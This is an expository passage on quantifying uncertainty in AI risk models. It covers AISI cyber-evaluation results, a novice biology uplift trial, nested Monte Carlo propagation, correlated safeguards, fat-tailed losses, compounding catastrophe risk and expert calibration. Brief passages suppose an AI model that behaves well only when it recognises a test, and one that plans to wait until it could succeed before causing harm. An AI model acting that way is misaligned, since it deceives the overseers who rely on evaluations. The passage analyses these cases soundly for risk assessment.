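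If the completion rate were known to be exactly 30%, chance alone would still make batches of ten runs differ, and about 92% of them would contain between one and five completed runs. But three completions in ten runs do not establish the rate. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 33% and a 90% interval from about 14% to 56%. A hundred runs with 30 completions would narrow the interval to roughly 23% to 38%. Uncertainty about the rate adds to chance variation and makes surprising batches more likely. The chance of six or more completions in the next ten runs is about 5% if the rate is known to be 30%, and about 14% if the analyst has only the first ten runs as evidence.

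The following month, AISI reported 6 completions in 10 runs for a newer version of the same model. The 90% interval for that version is about 35% to 80%, which overlaps the earlier version's interval. With separate uniform priors for the two versions, the newer one has about a 90% chance of having the higher completion rate. This is good evidence of improvement, but weaker than the doubling from 3 to 6 completions suggests.

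### What the interval leaves out

All of these intervals estimate only the rate the testers would find if they ran the same test many more times. A risk model needs the rate in real use, which can differ for several reasons.

Test conditions may be easier or harder than real ones. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, the attacker started with access to the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The interval of 14% to 56% applies to a small, weakly defended network, and the rate against a bank is probably lower. Touzet and colleagues say more generally that observing a model in a laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere.

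Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do (weak elicitation), which usually makes the test result too low. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and the results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might complete more than 3 runs in 10. Results of zero need particular care. The April version never completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems. AISI noted that it had become stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was only weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 runs. The rule of three would have put an upper limit on the April version's completion rate under the test conditions, but not on the rate for a later version or a better-equipped attacker.

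A test record without failures is also much weaker evidence if the model recognises tests. If it recognises 99% of them and always behaves well when it does, only about 10 of 1,000 tests without a failure show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate in such situations is then about 26% instead of 0.3%.

An analyst can represent some of these gaps by adding a parameter with its own distribution, such as the ratio of the success rate in real attacks to the rate in tests. This widens the interval and may shift it, but the new parameter usually rests on judgement, not on test data.

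### A second-order result from a laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured a quantity much closer to what a risk model needs. It tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that resembles building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading large language models (LLMs) of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks in a real laboratory. Of the 77 with LLMs, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible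 with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks after seeing the main result. The model uses data from all the tasks to estimate the effect on each one, and it allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The distribution behind this estimate is second-order in the sense described above, because it spreads belief over an unknown ratio of two success rates. It also relies on a form of exchangeability, since the prediction for a new task treats the five tasks as a sample from a wider population of similar ones.

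Taken at face value, the result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 LLMs raised novices' success on a typical task by more than a factor of 2.6. The evidence against larger effects on the whole sequence of tasks is weaker. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with LLMs and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25. Both rates were far too high, but the main result is too imprecise to rule out that ratio. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

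The interval also doesn't account for the steps that the trial left out. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and the participants never combined the tasks into one continuous project. The interval doesn't cover skilled users, who may be better at spotting a wrong answer, or models released since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. An analyst could reasonably use 0.74 to 2.62 as a range for how much mid-2025 AI helped a novice with one laboratory task, but would need separate evidence to extend it to a newer model or to the probability of an attack.

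## How is uncertainty carried through a risk model?

Once every input has a distribution, the analyst must work out the distribution of the result, a step that risk analysts call **propagation**. Multiplying the ends of the input ranges gives too wide a range for the result if the inputs are independent. In the illustrative model, the lower ends give 5 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00005 serious incidents a year and the upper ends give 80 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2. With independent inputs, the chance that all three exceed their 95th percentiles is only one in 8,000, and a rate of 2 a year is near the 99.7th percentile of r, not the 95th.

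### The exact answer for a product of lognormals

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: ln r = ln n + ln s + ln f. Each logarithm is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the variances (σ²) of independent quantities add.

| Quantity | σ | σ² |
|---|---|---|
| n | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| s | 1.40 | 1.96 |
| f | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| r | 1.90 | 3.63 |

The median of r is the product of the medians, 0.01 incidents a year. The 95th percentile is e^(1.645 × 1.90) ≈ 23 times the median, or about 0.23. The 5th percentile is the median divided by the same factor, or about 0.0004. The mean is 0.01 × e^(3.63/2), or about 0.061.

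The mean of r is six times its median because the distribution has a long upper tail. The 5% of possible rates above 0.23 account for about 60% of the mean. The ratio of mean to median is 1.4 for n, 2.7 for s and 1.6 for f, and multiplying these gives the ratio of about 6 for r. The mean of r is at about the 83rd percentile, so an analyst who accepts the model should think there is about an 83% chance that the true rate is lower than the mean.

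Few risk models are simple products of lognormals. For example, if an attacker has two independent routes to the same goal, with success probabilities P₁ and P₂, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂), and its distribution usually has no simple formula. In *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty*, Helton and Davis (2002) write the general problem as an integral over all the inputs and note that analysts have to approximate it in practice.

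### One loop

**Monte Carlo simulation** approximates the answer by drawing the inputs at random many times. For the illustrative model, the steps are:

1. Draw a value for each of n, s and f from its distribution.
2. Multiply them and store the product as one possible value of r.
3. Repeat 100,000 times.
4. Sort the results. The 5,000th from the bottom estimates the 5th percentile, the 95,000th estimates the 95th, and the average estimates the mean.

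With 100,000 draws, the estimates would usually be within about 3% of the exact figures. Monte Carlo simulation works for any formula a computer can evaluate. The US Environmental Protection Agency accepts it for risk assessment "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions".

The meaning of a simulation's output depends on which quantities are drawn at random. The simulation above draws only unknown rates, as the SaferAI method does, so it gives a range for the rate. A simulation can also hold the rates fixed and draw only chance outcomes. *The mc2d package*, a software manual by Pouillot, Delignette-Muller and colleagues, gives an invented example about children under three who eat ground beef contaminated with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. The amount of bacteria in the meat and the chance that each bacterium causes illness are fixed, while serving sizes, cooking and the number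 of surviving bacteria vary. The average risk of illness is about 5%, and 2.5% of the children face a risk above 20.3%. This spread comes from differences between children, not from uncertainty about the inputs.

To produce a forecast, an analyst can sample both kinds of uncertainty in the same loop. In the illustrative model, this adds a step that draws next year's number of incidents, given the rate r. If incidents are independent, the number follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of no incidents is e^(−r). The blended forecast is a 95.6% chance of no serious incidents next year, a 3.6% chance of exactly one and a 0.8% chance of two or more. This is the right forecast for someone who accepts the model, but it does not show how much of the 4.4% chance of an incident comes from ignorance of the rate.

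### Two loops

A two-loop simulation, also called nested or two-dimensional, keeps chance and ignorance apart. Pouillot and colleagues begin by sorting the inputs into fixed, variable, uncertain, and both variable and uncertain. An input of the last type, such as the number of attempts in a given year, needs two levels, one for the unknown average and one for the chance variation around it. The simulation then runs as follows:

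1. In the outer loop, draw one value for every unknown quantity.
2. In the inner loop, hold those values fixed, draw the chance outcomes many times, and record statistics such as the share of years with at least one incident.
3. Return to the outer loop, draw new values for the unknowns, and repeat.
4. For each statistic, take the median across the outer draws as the best estimate and the outer percentiles as the interval.

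The output is a family of curves, as in Kaplan and Garrick's full definition of risk. Each curve shows the variation due to chance alone if one set of values for the unknowns were correct, and the spread between curves shows the analyst's ignorance of those values. The analyst can plot all the curves together, which Pouillot and colleagues call a "spaghetti" plot, or summarise them with percentile bands. The table below gives three summary curves for the illustrative model.

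| Serious incidents in a year | Median curve | 95th percentile curve | Mean of all curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.0% | 20% | 4.4% |
| 2 or more | 0.005% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 3 or more | 0.00002% | 0.17% | 0.3% |

The mean column matches the blended forecast from a single loop, because averaging over the family combines the two kinds of uncertainty again. In the last row, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile. Under the model, there is less than a 1% chance that the true rate is above one incident a year, but those cases account for most of the average chance of three or more incidents.

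In the ground beef example, Pouillot and colleagues add an outer loop for the amount of bacteria and the chance that each bacterium causes illness. The best estimate of the average risk is 4.6%, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 7.9%. This interval shows the uncertainty in the average for all the children, whereas the earlier figure of 20.3% was for the most exposed children.

Helton and Davis describe a larger case, the 1996 assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico. The regulation limits the probability of releases of different sizes over 10,000 years. The analysts drew 100 sets of values for 57 unknown inputs and calculated a curve of release probabilities for each set. They repeated this twice with new draws to check whether the mean and percentile curves were stable, then pooled all 300 curves.

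A percentile curve may not match the curve produced by any single set of inputs. In the illustrative model it does, because each curve depends only on r and the curves never cross. If the unknowns also included how strongly incidents cluster, some curves would cross, and the 95th percentile curve would be made of pieces of different curves. A spaghetti plot would show the crossings, but percentile bands would not.

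### What the simulation costs

With 1,000 outer draws and 1,000 inner draws, a two-loop simulation evaluates the model a million times. This takes seconds for the illustrative model but is impractical for a model that takes an hour per run. *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) notes that the two-loop method often requires too much computation to be practical for large engineering systems. Sometimes the analyst can replace the inner loop with a formula. The Poisson formula does this for the illustrative model, so 1,000 outer draws give 1,000 exact curves. Most AI risk models need little computation, and obtaining the inputs from experts takes more effort.

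The number of draws needed depends on the width of the distribution. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, considers a lognormal quantity whose 95th percentile is ten times its median, the same width as s. For a 90% confidence interval no wider than 2% of the estimated value, the mean needs about 170,000 draws and the 95th percentile about 237,000. His conclusion that percentiles need more draws than means does not hold for wider distributions. By his formulas, r would need about a million draws for the mean and 440,000 for the 95th percentile. The mean needs more draws than the 95th percentile once that percentile is more than about 13 times the median, because more of the mean then comes from rare draws. With 10,000 draws, a common choice, the estimated mean of r would typically be within about 10% of the true mean, which is precise enough for inputs that rest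 on judgement.

**Latin hypercube sampling** makes better use of a small number of draws than ordinary random sampling. For 100 runs, the analyst divides each input's distribution into 100 intervals of equal probability, draws one value from each, and combines the inputs' values at random. Every input then has exactly one value in its top 1%, whereas 37% of ordinary random samples of 100 would have none there for a given input. Helton and Davis (2001), in *Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, repeated both methods on test problems and found that Latin hypercube samples tended to give more stable results. Latin hypercube sampling is often used for the outer loop. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024), for example, describes this use in simulations of nuclear reactors.

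The method covers each input evenly but not their combinations. In the illustrative model, about three quarters of the variance of r comes from combinations, such as a high n together with a high s, so the method would improve the estimate of the mean only modestly.

If an upper limit on the 95th percentile is enough, a small number of runs may be sufficient. The largest of N independent runs is below the 95th percentile only if all N runs are, which has probability 0.95ᴺ. With 90 runs, this is about 1%, so the largest result exceeds the 95th percentile with 99% confidence. *Numerical Sensitivity and Efficiency in the Treatment of Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainty* (Chojnacki, Baccou and Destercke, 2007) uses this reasoning to choose the number of runs before starting. It also treats unknown inputs as nested intervals instead of distributions. In its example, deciding in advance which summary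 the decision-maker wants cuts the number of calculations from 2,100 to 100 or 200. However, an upper limit found this way can be much too high. The largest of 90 draws of r would typically be about 1 incident a year, four times the true 95th percentile.

### When the inputs move together

The results so far assume independent inputs. The table gives results for the case where n, s and f tend to be high together, at three strengths of correlation between the logarithms of each pair. The median stays at 0.01 throughout.

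| Correlation between each pair | 5th percentile of r | 95th percentile of r | Mean of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0004 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.78 | about 0.3 |
| 1 (always high or low together) | 0.00005 | 2 | about 1.1 |

When inputs are fully correlated, their standard deviations add instead of their variances, so the shortcut of multiplying the ends of the ranges gives the correct interval. The lognormal formula would put the mean in the last row at 1.8, but with full correlation the impossible values of s and f above 1 are no longer negligible, so the last row resets those values to 1.

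Correlation can also narrow the range. If a well-publicised bypass mostly attracted curious people who meant no harm, s would be high when f was low. A correlation of −0.5 between s and f alone would reduce the 95th percentile from 0.23 to about 0.12. Assuming independence is therefore not always optimistic, and an analyst needs a reason to expect either positive or negative correlation.

One common reason is that two parts of the model use the same unknown number. Deng's example is a safety system with two identical pumps that fails only if both pumps do. The mean probability that one pump fails is 0.000139. Squaring it gives 1.9 in 100 million for both, but the correct mean is 5.8 in 100 million, three times higher. For any uncertain quantity X,

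E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

where E is the mean and Var the variance. Both pumps share one unknown failure rate, so if the rate for one is worse than expected, so is the rate for the other. The simulation must draw the rate once per run and use it for both pumps. Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and the NRC requires them to include it or show that its effect is negligible.

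The same error could appear in a model of AI safeguards. Suppose the company in the illustrative model makes every attempt pass through two filters of the same design. Both have the same unknown bypass rate s, and their errors are independent at any given rate. Drawing s separately for each filter would give a mean chance of about 0.07% that an attempt gets past both. Drawing it once for both gives about 0.4%, nearly six times as much. If a method that beats one filter also tends to beat the other, the errors are not independent and the chance is higher still.

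When the analyst knows why inputs are related, the clearest approach is to add the cause to the model as a **common parent**, a variable that influences several others. For example, the parent could be whether testers failed to bring out the AI system's full capabilities. Each simulation run would first sample whether this happened and, if so, sample all the affected inputs from higher distributions. Murray and colleagues did not include this parent in their models, but they expect it would be a "massive common cause of underestimation" and would outweigh any other parameter.

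An analyst who expects inputs to be related but cannot name the cause can use a **copula**, which describes how the inputs' percentiles are related without changing the distribution of any single input. In the most common type, the normal copula, the simulation draws correlated normal values, converts each to its percentile, and uses the corresponding input's value at that percentile. Pouillot and colleagues' software includes a simpler method, due to Iman and Conover, that reorders the values already drawn for each input so that their ranks have approximately the desired correlation.

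The normal copula has a weakness for risk work because the relationship it represents between inputs fades at the extremes. With a correlation of 0.5, if one input is above its 99th percentile, another has about a 13% chance of being above its own. That is well above the 1% for independent inputs, but it falls towards zero as the threshold rises. Inputs to an AI risk model could stay related at the extremes. For example, if someone published an easy way around the safeguards, n and s could both reach extreme values. Other copulas, such as the t copula, preserve the relationship at the extremes, but the analyst has little evidence to justify choosing them. Copulas also require experts to estimate more numbers, since a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs.

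Because of these difficulties, analysts often assume either no correlation or full correlation. According to *Sensitivity Study on the Correlation Level of Seismic Failures* (2023), nuclear analysts have for decades modeled groups of correlated earthquake failures as a single failure, as if the components always failed together, to keep the calculation manageable. Whether assuming full correlation is cautious depends on the system. If two components each have a 10% chance of failing and an accident requires both to fail, full correlation raises the accident's probability from 1% to 10%. If either failure is enough, full correlation lowers it from 19% to 10%. Calculating the result at both extremes takes little computation and often shows whether the correlation matters, although the true answer does not always lie between them.

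### Fat tails

Propagation carries forward only the uncertainty in the input distributions, and a common way of asking experts about harm leaves out the worst cases. Murray and colleagues, for example, ask about the average harm per successful attack. They instruct the language models that act as estimators to give an interval "reflecting your confidence in your estimation, not reflecting variance within a population". The answers therefore describe uncertainty about the average, while losses from individual attacks may vary far more.

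The difference matters most when losses have a **fat tail**, meaning that very large losses are rare but much more common than a normal distribution would imply. In the Pareto distribution, a standard example, the chance of a loss above x is (x₀/x)^α for x above the minimum loss x₀. A smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1.5 and the minimum loss is about $333,000, the average loss is $1 million. A loss ten times larger is then about 32 times rarer, and about one incident in 5,200 costs more than $100 million.

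Suppose an expert correctly estimates the average loss per incident, with a median of $1 million and a 90% interval from $0.5 million to $2 million. If an analyst fitted a lognormal distribution to this answer and used it to simulate individual losses, the simulation would effectively never produce a catastrophic loss above $100 million. But with 100 incidents a year, the Pareto distribution gives about a 2% chance of such a loss each year and about a 17% chance over a decade. The expected annual loss is $100 million in both cases, so an estimate of expected harm would not reveal the error.

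The expert will also tend to underestimate the average unless they allow for large losses they have not seen. In this example, the costliest one in a thousand incidents, those above about $33 million, account for a tenth of the average loss, and an expert who has seen a few dozen incidents has probably never seen one of these. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges probably lead to an underestimate of the total risk when tails are fat, and recommend modelling tail risks separately.

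Two loops can represent the tail if the analyst asks the expert about the spread of losses as well as the average. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes this approach for a quantity that varies across a population. The outer loop draws a mean and a variance from the expert's distributions, and the inner loop draws individual cases from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. For losses with a fat tail, the outer loop would need to draw α instead of a variance, and α is hard to estimate because extreme losses are rare. With the average held at $1 million, the chance that an incident costs more than $100 million is about 1 in 40,000 if α is 2 and about 1 in 2,200 if α is 1.2. An expert's estimate of the average does not determine α, so the analyst has to ask separately about the largest losses.

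## When does separating the two kinds change the answer?

Separating the two kinds changes the answer when one unknown number affects several events, as with ten years of operation, two safeguards of the same design or a thousand copies of one AI model. For one event in one year, the blended estimate is enough, which in the illustrative model is a 4.4% chance of at least one serious incident next year.

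### Ten years instead of one

Suppose the company wants the chance of at least one serious incident in the next ten years, and the rate r, though unknown, stays the same throughout. At a given rate, the chance of ten years without an incident is e^(−10r). The analyst averages this over the possible rates and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − E[e^(−10r)] ≈ 22%

A tempting shortcut starts from the one-year figure and compounds it. The chance of no incident in one year is 95.6%, so the shortcut gives

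1 − (E[e^(−r)])¹⁰ = 1 − 0.956¹⁰ ≈ 36%

The shortcut averages first and then multiplies. This is correct only if the company draws a new rate from the whole distribution every year, so that a high rate this year is no reason to expect a high rate next year.

The expected number of incidents is the same in both calculations, 10 × 0.061, or about 0.6. They differ in how the incidents cluster. If the rate is fixed and happens to be 0.23 a year, the company will probably have several incidents, but "at least one" counts them only once. Given that the decade has any incident at all, the expected number is about 2.8 with a fixed rate and 1.7 with a redrawn one. The gap widens with time:

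| Years | At least one incident, fixed rate | At least one incident, rate redrawn yearly | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 22% | 36% | 0.6 |
| 30 | 38% | 74% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 59% | 99% | 6 |

The fixed-rate column grows slowly because years without an incident are evidence of a low rate. After ten such years, the chance of an incident in the eleventh falls from 4.4% to about 1.5%, but the shortcut keeps it at 4.4% every year.

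Real cases often fall between the two columns. If the company replaced its safeguards every year, so that s was drawn anew each year while n and f stayed fixed, the ten-year chance would be about 29%. An insurer who pays a set amount per incident can ignore the difference because the expected cost is the same, but it matters to a company that one serious incident would bankrupt.

### Two safeguards, one unknown

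With safeguards, the question is usually whether they all fail, and here shared ignorance raises the risk. This is the state-of-knowledge correlation, which Apostolakis and Kaplan described in 1981 and which made the two filters of the same design much weaker than they seemed. The size of the effect depends on the width of the distribution. For two safeguards that share a lognormal miss rate with median m, the wrong and right calculations of the chance that both fail are

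- product of the mean rates: (m e^(σ²/2))² = m² e^(σ²)
- mean of the squared rate: m² e^(2σ²)

The second is larger by a factor of e^(σ²), which is about 7 for a miss rate distributed like s (median 0.01, 90% interval 0.001 to 0.1). The factor for the two filters was slightly lower because that calculation capped miss rates at 1. Shared miss rates above 0.1 have only a 5% probability, but they account for more than four fifths of the chance that both safeguards fail.

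The error is much larger with a third safeguard of the same design. Multiplying the mean rates gives about a 1 in 55,000 chance that all three fail, but the correct figure is about 1 in 580. The NRC warns that analysts who ignore the correlation may discard a combination of failures that belongs in the model, because they usually discard combinations whose calculated frequency is below some cut-off.

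Nuclear analysts have worked out when the correlation is small enough to ignore. *Treatment of Parameter and Modeling Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, uses the range factor, which for a lognormal quantity is the 95th percentile divided by the median. To keep the error in the total risk below 10%, joint failures of components with a shared failure rate can contribute at most the share given in the table.

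| Range factor of the shared rate | Two components must fail | Three components must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 18% | about 3% |
| 5 | about 8% | about 1% |
| 10 | about 2% | much less than 1% |

The miss rate in the example has a range factor of 10. If just 5% of a company's estimated risk came from two such safeguards failing together, the error would exceed 10%.

EPRI found that including the correlation raised the total risk by less than 10% in several sample reactor models, although the effect could be large for particular combinations of failures, such as two valves rupturing together. Reactor operators have long failure records, which keep the uncertainty ranges narrow. The NRC expects wider ranges for new reactor designs because they have no operating history, and an AI safeguard released last month has almost none.

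The NRC also distinguishes this state-of-knowledge correlation from common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components. The correlation comes from shared uncertainty about s, so it would disappear if the company learned that s was exactly 1%. A single attack method could still beat both filters. A model therefore needs to include the two effects separately.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) comments on a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. He argues that relations between the layers of safety make the probability of disaster higher than a simple "linear" calculation would give.

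### A thousand copies of one model

Copies of an AI model have the same learned parameters but sample their text separately, so given a known failure rate, their failures on separate tasks could be close to independent. But nobody knows the rate, and all the copies share it.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI model, each on one sensitive task, and the failure rate has the same distribution as the miss rate above. The expected number of failures is about 26. An analyst who wrongly draws a separate rate for each copy gets a 90% range of about 18 to 35 failures, while drawing one rate for all copies gives about 1 to 100. Copies that check one another's work have the same problem as the two safeguards above.

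*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 AI agents build portfolios and another acts as chief investment officer. It warns that if all of them run on one language model, what looks like diversification across 21 methods may be "a single hidden bet". It recommends using models from several developers and adding conventional programs that don't depend on a language model.

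Using models from several developers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Software engineers encountered this problem much earlier. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Their 27 programmers worked without contact, but people with similar training tend to misread a specification in similar ways.

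*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two newer studies of AI-written code. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with 48 programs from coding agents and found substantial shared failure. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that majority voting among five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. For example, if five programs each failed 10% of the time, independent failures would give the majority a failure rate of about 0.9%, but less than half that improvement would leave the rate above 5%.

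Models' errors can be highly correlated even without shared ignorance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But it defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. Part of the measured correlation may therefore come from chance that no forecaster could have predicted. The studies of wrong answers and failed programs are better evidence of shared ignorance because their questions had answers that a better model could have found.

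### Does a small yearly risk of catastrophe add up?

The multi-year calculation matters most for catastrophes that can happen only once. The expected number of extinctions means little, so the answer depends entirely on the chance of at least one. Some people who worry about advanced AI have reasoned that if running a certain system for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ chance, or about 95%. By the same reasoning, running sixty copies for one month would be equally dangerous.

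The calculation assumes that the months are independent, but the 5% could instead express doubt about a fixed fact. For example, the system might have a 95% probability of being harmless and a 5% probability of destroying the world as soon as anyone switches it on. Running it for a month, for five years or in sixty copies would then carry the same 5% risk. Other readings of the 5% fall between these two extremes.

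| What the 5% for the first month means | Risk over 60 months |
|---|---|
| A known 5% chance each month, independent of other months | 95% |
| An unknown but constant monthly chance, with distribution Beta(1, 19) | 76% |
| A 10% probability that the system has a 50% monthly chance of catastrophe, and otherwise none | 10% |
| A 5% probability that the system is fatal at once, and otherwise harmless | 5% |

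In the Beta(1, 19) row, the monthly chance is probably between 0.3% and 15%, and the chance of surviving T months is 19/(19 + T). Someone who survived all sixty months would put the risk in the next month at 1 in 80, down from 1 in 20.

Risk compounds over repeated use only if the uses are independent draws, and the labels "aleatory" (due to chance) and "epistemic" (due to ignorance) are only a rough guide to whether they are. Suppose training produces a dangerous system from 5% of its random starting points. The uncertainty before training is aleatory, but the draw happens once, so running the finished system for longer adds no further risk. Now suppose instead that 1% of the questions people might ask would trigger a disastrous answer, and nobody knows which. The answer to any one question may be settled in advance, so the uncertainty is arguably all epistemic, but the risk still grows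 with each new question because each is effectively a fresh draw from the pool.

Survival is also weaker evidence of safety than the simplest version of the argument implies. If a dangerous system would strike on the first day, surviving that day proves the system safe. But a system that can plan might wait until it could succeed. If it would wait two years, surviving 23 months leaves the probability that it is dangerous at its initial 5%. Waiting doesn't raise the total risk, which is also still 5%.

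The risk may also change over time. Engineers who run large computer services expect most failures soon after they install something new. If AI systems behave the same way, most of the 5% falls in the first few days, and compounding the first month's figure greatly overstates the later risk. But a system that keeps learning, or that people give more access each year, may become more dangerous with time. If the monthly chance is constant, even if unknown, the total risk lies between the first month's figure and the compounded one, but if the chance rises, the total can exceed both.

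Uncertainty about which reading is correct does not justify choosing the lowest figure. Suppose an analyst gives 80% probability to the fixed-fact reading and 20% to the independent monthly risk. Both give a 5% risk for the first month. Over five years, the risk stays at 5% under the first reading but rises to about 95% under the second, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95%, or about 23%. The second reading contributes about 19 of those 23 percentage points, despite having only a 20% probability.

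One response is to ask for the probability that a system causes a catastrophe during its whole working life, which people may find easier to judge than a monthly rate. A monthly rate is still useful to someone who plans to run a system briefly, or who hopes to be better prepared by the time most of the risk arrives.

Touzet and colleagues regard the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. For one unchanged system, this favours the lower rows of the table, but it is less reassuring for a series of new systems. Suppose a company releases ten models in turn, each with a 5% probability of a dangerous disposition. If a shared training method makes either all ten dangerous or none, the chance of at least one dangerous model is 5%. If the training runs are independent, it is 40%. If the method produces dangerous models at an unknown rate with a Beta(1, 19) distribution, it is about 34%.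 Successive models from one company share much of their data and method but are not copies, so 5% is probably too low, but nobody has measured the facts that determine by how much.

### When the split is not worth the cost

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty cannot change the expected number of incidents when the formula is a simple sum over years. It also makes little difference when incidents are very rare over the whole period. If the rates in the illustrative model were 100 times lower, the ten-year chance of an incident would be 0.57% with a fixed rate and 0.60% with a redrawn one, a difference too small to justify a week of nested simulation.

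Sometimes reclassifying the uncertainty changes the results but not the decision. PNNL, a US national laboratory, set out to check for this in a reactor-safety analysis where it was hard to judge which inputs were random, by classifying the uncertainty in alternative ways and seeing whether the conclusions relevant to decisions changed. The same check on the illustrative model gives ten-year chances of 22% and 36%. A company that would withhold its system at any chance above 10% would withhold it either way and doesn't need to settle the classification, but a company with a limit of 30% has to settle whether the rate persists.

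When parameters are shared, separating the two kinds of uncertainty often takes less work than deciding whether it is needed. EPRI accepts single-value estimates when the combinations of failures that dominate the result contain no shared rates, but admits that checking this can require a detailed review. The NRC notes that establishing whether the correlation from shared rates matters may take as much work as including it. In a new simulation, including it takes almost no extra work.

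## How should disagreement among experts and models enter the range?

The experts who supply a risk model's inputs usually disagree, and rival models built from the same inputs can differ even more. An analyst who averages out these differences, or simulates only one of several plausible models, gets a range that is too narrow no matter how many draws the simulation makes. Experts' own ranges are also usually too narrow.

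### Why experts' ranges miss too often

An expert is **calibrated** if their 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Most people's intervals contain it much less often. In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that should have missed the answer only 2% of the time. Roughly 40% missed, and about a fifth still did after the students had seen their results and tried again. The usual explanation is that people adjust too little in either direction from a best guess and leave out possibilities they have not imagined, though a narrow range also sounds more expert than a wide one.

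*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which experienced teachers gave better ranges than students on technical questions in their own field, but not on general knowledge.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an example closer to AI risk. METR evaluates AI models and needs to know how long its test tasks take a skilled human. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, its researchers estimate the time. Where a recorded time was also available, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of it. A researcher whose best guess is two hours would therefore need a range from 30 minutes to eight hours to be right about 80% of the time.

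Overconfident inputs can make the upper end of the range much too low. Suppose the stated 90% intervals for n, s and f in the illustrative model each had only a 75% chance of containing the true value. Widening them to proper 90% intervals would leave the median of r at 0.01 serious incidents a year but raise its 95th percentile from 0.23 to roughly 0.8.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

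Murray and colleagues elicit estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which SaferAI has used with nine cybersecurity experts. The protocol adds discussion to the older Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see only a summary of the group's answers after each. Analysts usually give each expert equal weight when combining the final estimates.

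Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they are calibrated. Each expert answers a set of **seed questions**, to which the analyst knows the answers and the expert does not, by stating a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic that measures the mismatch:

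T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of seed questions, pₖ is the share of true values that should land in bin k, and sₖ is the share that did. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance.

With 20 seed questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a T of 1.8 and a calibration score of 0.62. An expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, whose 90% intervals missed the true value on eight of the 20 questions, has a T of 12.4 and a calibration score of about 0.006. The product of the calibration score and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, determines each expert's weight. Information scores seldom differ by more than a few-fold, so the first expert would get almost all the weight here. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

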